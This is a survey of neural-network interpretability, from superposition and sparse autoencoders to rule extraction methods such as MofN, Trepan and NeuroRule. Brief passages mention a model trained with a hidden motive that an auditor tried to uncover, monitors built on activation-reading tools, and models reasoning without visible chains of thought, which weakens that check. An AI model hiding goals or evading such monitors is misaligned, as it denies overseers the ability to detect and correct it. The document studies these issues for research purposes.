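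Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. They trained small networks to pass five inputs of unequal importance through two neurons and then reconstruct them. When all the inputs were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. But the experiment gave the networks more inputs than neurons and rewarded them for reconstructing those inputs, so the results don't establish how much superposition there is in large networks.

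### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes the activity *x* of a layer, turns it into a much longer list of features *f*, and rebuilds the activity from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features so that only a few are active at once. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into "chess 0, taxes 1, whales 0". Anthropic applied the method to the 512 neurons of a small language model and found more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

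These features leave out part of what the layer does. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a language model's predictions get when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activity at one layer. They usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, a figure extrapolated from scaling trends. Tracing a computation through several layers takes several autoencoders, which can make the predictions even worse.

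The features can also mislead. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found features that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" but did not activate on certain words, such as "short", because a more specific feature activated instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30% of the features matched. Autoencoders can find features that score well on common measures of readability even in untrained language models with random weights. A readable list of features is therefore weak evidence that the network uses those features.

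### Readable neurons in newer models

By 2026 several researchers had returned to studying neurons directly, in the layers that alternate with a language model's attention layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe the model's computations as sparsely with these neurons as with autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder.

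Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, went further in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that their discoverers and the rest of the field misread them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty to a design that made the deep layers overflow and to weak tools for examining them.

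Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many poles that seem to mix unrelated jobs make sense once we see how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

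In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using an older model and older tools. Part of the gap between that figure and the 90% may come from what counts as one job. Cammarata's Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata treats as offshoots of one job. The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the threshold for weak activity and is only a rough indication.

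*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports firmer measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each word or piece of a word to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons for each word or piece, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy comparison, since random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73%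 of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a language model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes it fire. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to a running total that later layers read. A tool called the J-lens turns that list into words by estimating how a small change at one layer affects the output on average. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

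One of their examples shows why the older measure made neurons look harder to interpret. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about John the Evangelist. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases. Someone who reads only this neuron still can't tell which John the model is about to name. The measurement also depends on the J-lens, which is still being revised. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy parts of the texts corrupt its averages, and offer a version that discards much of the noise.

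### What a readable neuron leaves unexplained

Even if every neuron had an accurate label, a reader would have to combine a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, counts the neurons that each of 23 open models needs to keep its error from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each word or piece of a word rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in all four families of dense models (those not built as mixtures of experts). For the model that Goodfire tested, the reply puts the share at about 18% rather than 7.8% after including a group of always-on neurons that Goodfire had left out.

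Suppose a bank used the largest of these models to assess loan applications, and had a correct label for each of its 286,000 neurons. A label such as "missed payments" would describe only one neuron. The bank would still have to work out how that neuron combined with the others and with the attention layers, and whether the decision would have changed without it. Shone and Dunlap found a version of this problem with simple facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved stood for something related to the fact.

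Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may also fail on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a sample of typical text helps least.

Readable neurons still have practical uses. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

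These findings weaken the claim that the contents of networks are too tangled to understand. They do much less to show that people can follow a large network's decisions, because its size and the interactions among its parts are enough to prevent that.

### A small network, reverse-engineered

If a network is small enough, researchers can work out its whole algorithm as well as name its parts. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer network of the kind used in language models to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered the others correctly too, so it had not just memorised the answers.

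It works with angles, like someone adding hours on a clock face:

1. It places each number on a circle with 113 equal steps of about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying cosines and sines, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine. The total here is 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees.
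3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the answer's own angle. The answer 37 is at 117.9 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

On this circle, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, and a small error could make it outscore the correct answer, 37. The network avoids this by using five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 steps around the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps around the others. If all five circles had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

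Nanda and colleagues found the circles by breaking the weights down into regular waves, only a few of whose frequencies mattered. Removing those frequencies ruined the answers, while removing the others did no harm. It remained unclear how the network multiplied, since a ReLU neuron cannot. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) later showed that, in a closely related network, a layer of these neurons works around this limit by approximating the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle.

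The one-line formula answer = (a + b) mod 113 is a surrogate for this network. Its fidelity is practically 100%, though it involves no circles, angles or cosines. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use or replace the network. But the formula can't explain how the network gets its answers, or predict what it would do if some of its weights were damaged.

### One task, several explanations

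In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the assumption that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. They consider this assumption essential because without it researchers would have to start over with every network.

Modular addition has become a test of this assumption. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that some networks solve the same problem in another way. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but then take the midpoint between the two positions. For 100 and 50 on the first circle, the midpoint lies at 238.9 degrees, and doubling this gives the same 117.9 degrees as before. The midpoint is only 0.18 of the radius from the centre, so the signal is weak, and the network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. Small changes in design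 or starting weights determined which method a network learned, and some networks used both at once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one more abstract procedure. If so, whether the networks "do the same thing" depends on how detailed the explanation is.

Even a single network can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. For example, if a network answers yes when exactly one of two facts holds, one might describe its steps as "at least one holds" and "not both hold", combined by "and", or as "only the first holds" and "only the second holds", combined by "or". Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations for small networks that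 compute such logical functions. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's internal activity, and the same algorithm could match different parts of it.

The networks were tiny, and stricter tests might rule out some of the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. An engineer could accept that, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down has more reason to object, because two explanations that pass the same tests could describe different steps. This ambiguity is separate from the freedom to rescale and reorder neurons, because the explanations differ even when the weights are fixed. An inherently interpretable model can also be written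 in many equivalent forms, but the bank can show which one it runs.

### Networks built to be taken apart

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

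They then gave the models simple tasks in the programming language Python and, for each task, removed as many parts as possible while the model still performed well. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The model first detects the opening quotation mark and its kind. An attention step then copies this information to the end of the text, and the model outputs the matching mark. This circuit is close to a program, and a person can check every step.

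Another circuit, which tracks nested brackets, estimates the depth of nesting by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long text would dilute the average, and they fooled the model this way. With a correct explanation of the circuit, they could predict errors that ordinary test examples might have missed.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with similar abilities, and the readable circuits they found cover only simple tasks. A lender with a few dozen inputs could probably supply that much computing power, but it could train a scorecard instead.

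### Translating activity into text

The teams with the most experience of taking networks apart have scaled back their efforts to explain them completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. It had long tried to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but its main focus is now safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Complete accounts have proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already bases monitors on these tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey gives urgency as one reason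 for the change, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes reading what they write a less dependable check.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first takes the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one point in a text and writes a description in English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The measure of success is

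1 − (reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activity)

which is 0 for always guessing the average activity and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the researchers also tested it in other ways. In one case, the description mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the word to rhyme with "grab it". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line to fit the edited description about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, though the failures show that the connection is loose.

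The descriptions also include made-up details. In the same rhyme experiment, one quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that anyone can catch such an error by checking the text, but false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch. It advises looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirming them by other means. Researchers also tested the tool on a model they had given a hidden motive. An automated auditor uncovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

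Anyone can read such text, which is what advocates of symbolic models want. But unlike a description of activity, a rule list turns an applicant's facts into a decision, so one can check how well it matches the network's decisions. The description's score measures how well it preserves the numbers inside the network, and it could preserve most of them while omitting the one consideration that tipped the decision. It also covers only one moment in one case, so nobody can apply it to the next applicant.

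The descriptions are therefore a poor substitute for rules in a credit network with thirty named inputs. They are more useful for a large language model whose behaviour nobody can yet write as a short set of rules. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions suggested the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. That led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers could confirm the cause by looking at the data, so the descriptions did not have to be exact.

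## Experiments that turn trained networks into rules

Unlike a description of a network's activity, a set of rules can classify new cases. Researchers can therefore run the rules and the network on the same cases and count how often they agree and how often each is right. They have done this since around 1990, mostly using small networks with named inputs.

### MofN: grouping similar weights

The most direct way to turn a neuron into rules is to look for every set of inputs whose weights are enough to make it fire. For the credit neuron, any two of the three facts are enough, which gives three rules, one for each pair. Each extra input doubles the number of sets to check, so a neuron with 20 inputs has about a million. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) capped the number of rules in such a search and still got about 300 for each of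 two genetics problems. Many of these rules were fragments of one M-of-N rule, so they designed MofN, a method that searches for M-of-N rules directly.

The credit neuron has weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 and a bias of −3.0. MofN converts it in six steps:

1. Group similar weights. Each weight starts in its own group, and the two closest groups merge until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here all three weights end up together.
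2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which is 2.0.
3. Drop any group that never affects whether the neuron fires. The only group here decides everything, so it stays.
4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when a neuron fires. For this neuron, any bias between −4 and −2 gives the same decisions, so −3.0 can stay.
5. Write the neuron as a rule: deny if 2.0 × (number of facts that hold) is more than 3.0.
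6. Simplify. The number of facts must be more than 1.5, so the rule becomes "Deny if at least 2 of 3".

In another neuron, a whole group of inputs can be dropped. Three inputs have weights near 6.1, four have weights near 1.1, and the neuron fires if the sum exceeds 10.9. One large weight plus all four small ones makes only 10.5, while two large ones make 12.2 on their own. The small weights therefore never matter, and the rule is "2 of 3" again. When arithmetic alone can't determine whether a group matters, MofN switches off each group in turn and drops those that make no difference on any training example. A group that matters only for a rare kind of applicant can therefore be dropped if the training data include no such applicants.

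The method assumes that every neuron is almost fully on or off and that training doesn't change what a neuron stands for. Towell and Shavlik could reasonably assume this because they built their networks from existing rules. Each conclusion in the starting rules became a neuron with heavy weights on its conditions, and light weights on other inputs allowed training to correct the rules. Each neuron therefore had a name before training, and the name usually still fitted afterwards. Networks that start from random weights violate these assumptions.

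Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested MofN on two kinds of DNA sequence. Promoters are stretches where a cell begins copying a gene, and splice junctions are the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The starting rules classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. The rules extracted after training classified unseen examples about as well as the networks did, and better than rules from the search through sets of inputs. On promoters, they were also more accurate than Either, a program that corrects rules without using a network.

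In earlier runs, the extracted rules were more accurate than the networks. The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the training to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. This suggests that grouping and dropping weights had removed some of those details.

Biologists could also learn from the promoter rules. The network had learned to ignore a large part of the starting rules, and the Either system dropped the same part, so the cause was probably the data rather than the extraction. The new rules also tolerated some mismatches, whereas the starting rules required every listed base (DNA letter) to match.

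These rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections, but several were still weighted sums. One multiplies seven counts of matching bases by weights from −3.1 to 5.0 and checks whether the sum exceeds 10. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer quoted this rule as a reason to doubt that MofN's output is fully symbolic.

Their alternative compares a neuron's weights with the ideal weights for each M-of-N rule and picks the closest rule. Over 46 billion such rules exist for 20 inputs, but they proved that 110 comparisons are enough with Gallant's coding of true as +1 and false as −1. With this coding, the credit neuron has weights of 1.05, 0.95 and 1.0 and a bias of zero. The ideal weights for "2 of 3" are all 1, and the squared differences add up to 0.005, or 0.17% of the sum of the neuron's squared weights. By the same measure, the error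 for "late payment alone" is 63%.

On promoters, this method produced a single rule, which requires at least 5 of 13 listed bases to be in specified positions. The rule was right on 87.6% of new examples, compared with 94.2% for the original network. Alexander and Mozer give 93–96% for Towell and Shavlik's longer rules, though those came from networks that were given biological knowledge before training. On two other problems, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. Rules that predicted the party of members of Congress from their votes scored 95.9%, against 95.7% for the network, and rules for classifying breast tumours scored 95.2%, against 95.8%.

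### Trepan: asking the network about invented cases

MofN needs access to the weights and a network built in a special way. Trepan needs neither, because it uses the network only as an oracle, something that gives an answer for any case. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe how it grows a decision tree from those answers:

1. The network classifies its own training examples. Its answers replace the true ones, and all the examples go to the root of the tree.
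2. Trepan picks the unfinished branch where more detail could increase fidelity the most. The score is the share of cases that reach the branch, multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets different from the network. A branch with 40% of cases and 90% fidelity scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so it comes before one with 10% of cases and 70% fidelity, which scores 0.03.
3. It invents more cases for this branch, until it has at least 1,000, and asks the network about them.
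4. It chooses the test that best separates the network's answers and splits the branch.
5. A branch is finished when almost all its cases get the same answer. The whole tree stops growing at 15 tests.

Decision trees often have too little data to choose their lower tests reliably. If a tree is grown from 270 patients, for example, only about 17 are left in each branch after four even splits. Trepan solves this problem by generating as many extra cases as it needs and using the trained network to label them.

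Trepan's tests can be M-of-N rules. Suppose it is copying the credit rule and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. It measures each test by its gain ratio, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. "Late payment?" scores 0.19. Trepan then tries adding conditions, and "late payment and high debt?" scores 0.38. Adding the third fact but still requiring only two gives "at least 2 of 3", which scores 1. The finished tree has one test, whereas an ordinary tree for this rule needs five.

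Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5, a widely used program that builds decision trees from data. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, recognise promoters in DNA, find the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predict the party of members of Congress from their votes.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in tree (C4.5, Trepan) |
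|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5, 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2, 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0, 10.0 |
| Votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1, 11.2 |

The trees copied from networks were more accurate than those grown from the data on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. This is good evidence that training a network first and then copying it can produce a better readable model. But the networks also beat C4.5 on every problem, so copying them had room to improve accuracy, and that room might be smaller with newer programs that learn readable models directly. Counting only tests also makes Trepan's trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N test can contain several conditions. Counted by conditions, its trees are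 much smaller for protein coding (36 against 155), slightly larger for heart disease and votes, and about twice as large for promoters.

### Being faithful or being right

Fidelity alone gives only a range for the accuracy of the rules, such as the 85% to 95% in the earlier example. When there are only two possible answers, one can work out where in this range they fall and why. In every disagreement, either the network or the rules must be right. Let *a* be the share of all cases in which only the network is right, and *b* the share in which only the rules are right. Then

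1 − fidelity = a + b

accuracy of the rules = accuracy of the network − a + b

Trepan's heart disease tree disagreed with the network on 5.9% of the 303 patients, or roughly 18. The network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the tree, so it was right in about 13 of these disagreements (4.3% of all patients) and the tree was right in about 5 (1.6%).

On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of cases, and the tree was right in about two-fifths of these. A laboratory that replaced the network with the readable tree would therefore lose only three percentage points of accuracy. But if it used the tree to explain the network's decisions, about one in seven explanations would be for a decision the network didn't make.

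Zhou had encountered the conflict between fidelity and accuracy with an extraction method that gave either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or the reverse, depending on its settings. Several research groups had also extracted rules that were more accurate than the original networks.

### Łukasiewicz networks: forcing the weights to be logical

One way to avoid the conflict is to train a network that already is a formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with a logic in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1:

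not a = 1 − a

a and b = max(0, a + b − 1)

a or b = min(1, a + b)

The activation function in these networks sets negative sums to 0 and sums above 1 to 1. A neuron with two weights of 1 computes exactly "and" if its bias is −1, and "or" if its bias is 0. A weight of −1 stands for "not", with a matching change to the bias. If training can bring every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and every bias to a suitable whole number, anyone can read the formula off the network without approximation.

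A neuron with whole-number weights and bias isn't always a simple "and" or "or", as the credit rule shows. A neuron with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 computes "2 of 3" for yes/no facts, but with three inputs "and" needs a bias of −2 and "or" a bias of 0. In such cases, Leandro's procedure splits the neuron into smaller ones with two inputs each and keeps the closest match. One of the best it can find here is "(late payment or high debt) and short history", which wrongly approves applicants who have a late payment and high debt but a long history. A network with several neurons could express the rule exactly, if training happened to produce the right weights.

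Leandro compares three ways of getting whole-number weights. The Levenberg–Marquardt method takes large, calculated steps towards a good decimal solution while pulling the weights towards whole numbers, but the weights do not always reach them. Straight-through estimation computes answers with rounded weights but stores and adjusts the unrounded ones. The proximal method adds one penalty, w²(1 − w²), which is zero only if the weight *w* is −1, 0 or 1, and another that pushes weights to zero.

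A run of the proximal method on the same heart disease data that Trepan used kept only 5 of 22 inputs:

disease = not A and not B

A = (not high blood pressure) and (not ST depression) and (not narrowed vessels)

B = (high maximum heart rate) and (not narrowed vessels) and (not type 4 chest pain)

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, and type 4 is the data set's code for patients without chest pain. All measurements are scaled to run from 0 to 1. One healthy patient has a blood pressure of 0.27, a maximum heart rate of 0.79, and 0 for everything else, so A is 0.73 and B is 0.79. "Not A" is 0.27 and "not B" is 0.21. These add up to less than 1, so the value for disease is 0, and only a value above 0.5 would count as a diagnosis.

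Someone who reads the rules as ordinary statements can still get the wrong answer. Suppose another patient has 0.4 for blood pressure, 0.4 for ST depression, 0.2 for maximum heart rate and 0 for the rest. Blood pressure and ST depression are both in the lower half of their ranges, so this reader would call A true and the patient healthy. But the formula gives A a value of only 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 − 2 = 0.2. B is also 0.2, so disease is 0.6 and the patient gets the diagnosis. In effect, the formula adds up small risks, as a points scorecard does.

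*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) avoids this problem by using Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. Rounding the inputs to yes or no and then applying the formula always gives the same answer as applying the formula first and rounding the result. The network can therefore be converted into ordinary yes/no rules with no loss. Łukasiewicz logic doesn't have this property.

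The heart disease formula was right for 85.0% of the patients held back for testing. There were only about 60 of these patients, so the margin of error is around nine percentage points either way. The formula was also a selected result, evidently from a run outside Leandro's main comparison. In that comparison, the proximal method scored 60.0% on this data set in all ten trials, the same as calling every patient healthy. Leandro does not explain the difference.

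The averages over ten trials are much less impressive:

| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% |

The best average accuracy on each data set is between 60.0% and 71.4%. The breast cancer figure is arguably 57.2%, because on that data set the Levenberg–Marquardt weights never became whole numbers and the proximal method put every patient in the same class. On heart disease, the best average is less than a percentage point above the accuracy of calling everyone healthy, while Trepan's trees averaged 81.8%.

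The three MONK problems come from a 1991 summer school where researchers compared learning programs by having them classify invented robots. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) reports that several programs, including an ordinary neural network, classified every robot in MONK-1 correctly. The best Łukasiewicz average on that problem is 60.0%.

### The formula that was 97.2% accurate

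According to Leandro, only one formula in the experiments was fully exact, meaning every neuron matched a logical connective, though the neurons in the heart disease formula, as printed, also appear to do so. Leandro's exact formula came from a Levenberg–Marquardt run on MONK-3 and puts a robot in the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue. It classified 97.2% of the test robots correctly. Leandro attributes the 2.8% it got wrong to incorrect labels, because the data set contains 5% noise.

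The original description by Thrun and colleagues contradicts this. It places the noise in the training set, where 6 of 122 robots have the wrong label. The test set consists of all 432 possible robots. A copy of the data set's description on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, also places the noise in the training set. Several programs scored 100% on this test in 1991, which would have been nearly impossible if some of the test labels had been wrong.

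The true rule has a second part, which also puts a robot in the class if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. This matters only for robots with octagonal bodies, since the others with green jackets are already in the class. With three head shapes, smiling or not, and a tie or not, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 octagonal robots with a green jacket and a sword. These are 2.8% of the 432 robots, so the missing part of the rule accounts exactly for the errors.

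The formula accurately describes a network that had learned only part of the rule. This failure is understandable because the training set would contain only about three of these 12 robots on average, along with six mislabeled examples. Alexander and Mozer had also reached 97.2% on MONK-3 in the 1990s, using a network with no hidden layer.

### NeuroRule: evolving rules to match a network

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, search for rules by imitating natural selection. They begin with 100 rule sets and score each by how often it gives the same answer as the network. Higher-scoring sets are more likely to produce offspring, which combine rules from two parents and undergo random changes, such as a new threshold or an extra condition. This continues for 200 generations. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

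Kodavanti and colleagues tested the rules on three medical data sets. They trained each network only on patients whose measurements were all in the middle of the range, then tested it both on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. These are the average accuracies when the middle 80% of the data counted as inside the range:

| Data set and patients | Network | Rules | Short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
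| Breast cancer, inside | 100.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, outside | 75.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Heart disease, inside | 88.8% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Heart disease, outside | 77.7% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Diabetes, inside | 74.9% | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| Diabetes, outside | 69.2% | 70.0% | 69.8% |

The goal of conciseness made the rules much smaller and hardly changed their accuracy. In this setting, it reduced the average number of conditions from 39 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132 to 7 for heart disease and from 103 to 6 for diabetes. A person could check seven heart disease conditions in a few minutes, but nobody could easily check how 132 interact.

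On data outside the training range, the rules beat the network they had copied in seven of the nine combinations of data set and range. The exceptions were breast cancer and diabetes when the training range was the middle 95% of the data. On breast cancer patients outside that range, the network scored 98.7% and the rules 93.3%. Kodavanti and colleagues think simple rules capture general principles, while networks also fit details that don't carry over. They trained the networks with default settings, so more careful training might have narrowed the gap.

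The same result makes the rules poor explanations of the network. The search for rules tries to increase fidelity, but the paper reports no fidelity figures. The accuracies still put an upper limit on fidelity. On the unusual breast cancer patients, the short rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so the two must have disagreed about at least 16.6% of these patients. A doctor who consulted the rules to understand the network's diagnoses would be misled most often about unusual patients.

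The experiment also tests whether the network was needed. NeuroRule builds on Evoter, a program that evolves the same kind of rules from the patients' true diagnoses. Without the conciseness goal, copying the network was more accurate than learning from the diagnoses in 15 of 18 comparisons, perhaps because the network's answers are less noisy than the real data. With the goal, copying was more accurate in only 8 of 18, so learning short rules directly from the diagnoses worked just as well.

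Privacy rules or commercial secrecy sometimes prevent access to the training data, leaving only the network. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by creating artificial patients, with each measurement chosen at random between its minimum and maximum, and using the network to diagnose them. Inside the training range, rules evolved on these patients were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate than rules evolved on real patients, and outside it they were up to 4.6 points less accurate.

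They attribute the loss to the rules also copying the network's unreliable answers in regions where the training data included few real patients. Trepan generates somewhat more realistic cases because it draws each value according to its frequency in the training data. But it draws the values separately, so it could still generate a twenty-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

### From recurrent networks to programs

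A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores information about earlier items in a set of numbers, its memory. If these numbers always fall into a few separate clusters, a researcher can treat each cluster as a named state and list how each input moves the network from one state to another. Zhou notes that researchers were extracting these state machines by the early 1990s.

Adding two binary numbers from right to left is an example. The network has to remember only whether there is a 1 to carry, so two states are enough. At each step, the program needs two rules:

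- The new carry is 1 if at least 2 of the two digits and the old carry are 1.
- The digit to write is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1.

Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated the whole process. Their system, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task, converts its memory into whole numbers, searches for simple formulas that reproduce each step, and writes the result as a Python program. MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30 by writing code directly.

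The comparison with GPT-4 is outdated, since newer models write far better code. But the experiment still shows that an automatic method can recover a complete program from some trained networks. The quotation-mark circuit described above came later and is a single routine from a language model trained to be sparse.

### What happens as networks grow

Most rule extraction methods date from a time when networks had one or two hidden layers. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) lists 14 methods, of which only DeepRED was designed for deeper networks. DeepRED describes each layer with rules based on the previous layer, then merges these into rules based on the inputs.

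Merging can make the rules explode in number. Suppose every neuron computes "2 of 3", and each gets its three inputs from separate neurons in the layer before:

| Layers | Input facts | If-then rules after merging | M-of-N rules without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,187 | 13 |
| 4 | 81 | 14,348,907 | 40 |

Forty short rules are manageable, but 39 of them define intermediate concepts that need names. Towell and Shavlik had names because they built their networks from existing rules. An ordinary deep network has no such names. Researchers can now label many neurons in language models, but large models use far too many neurons at once for a person to follow.

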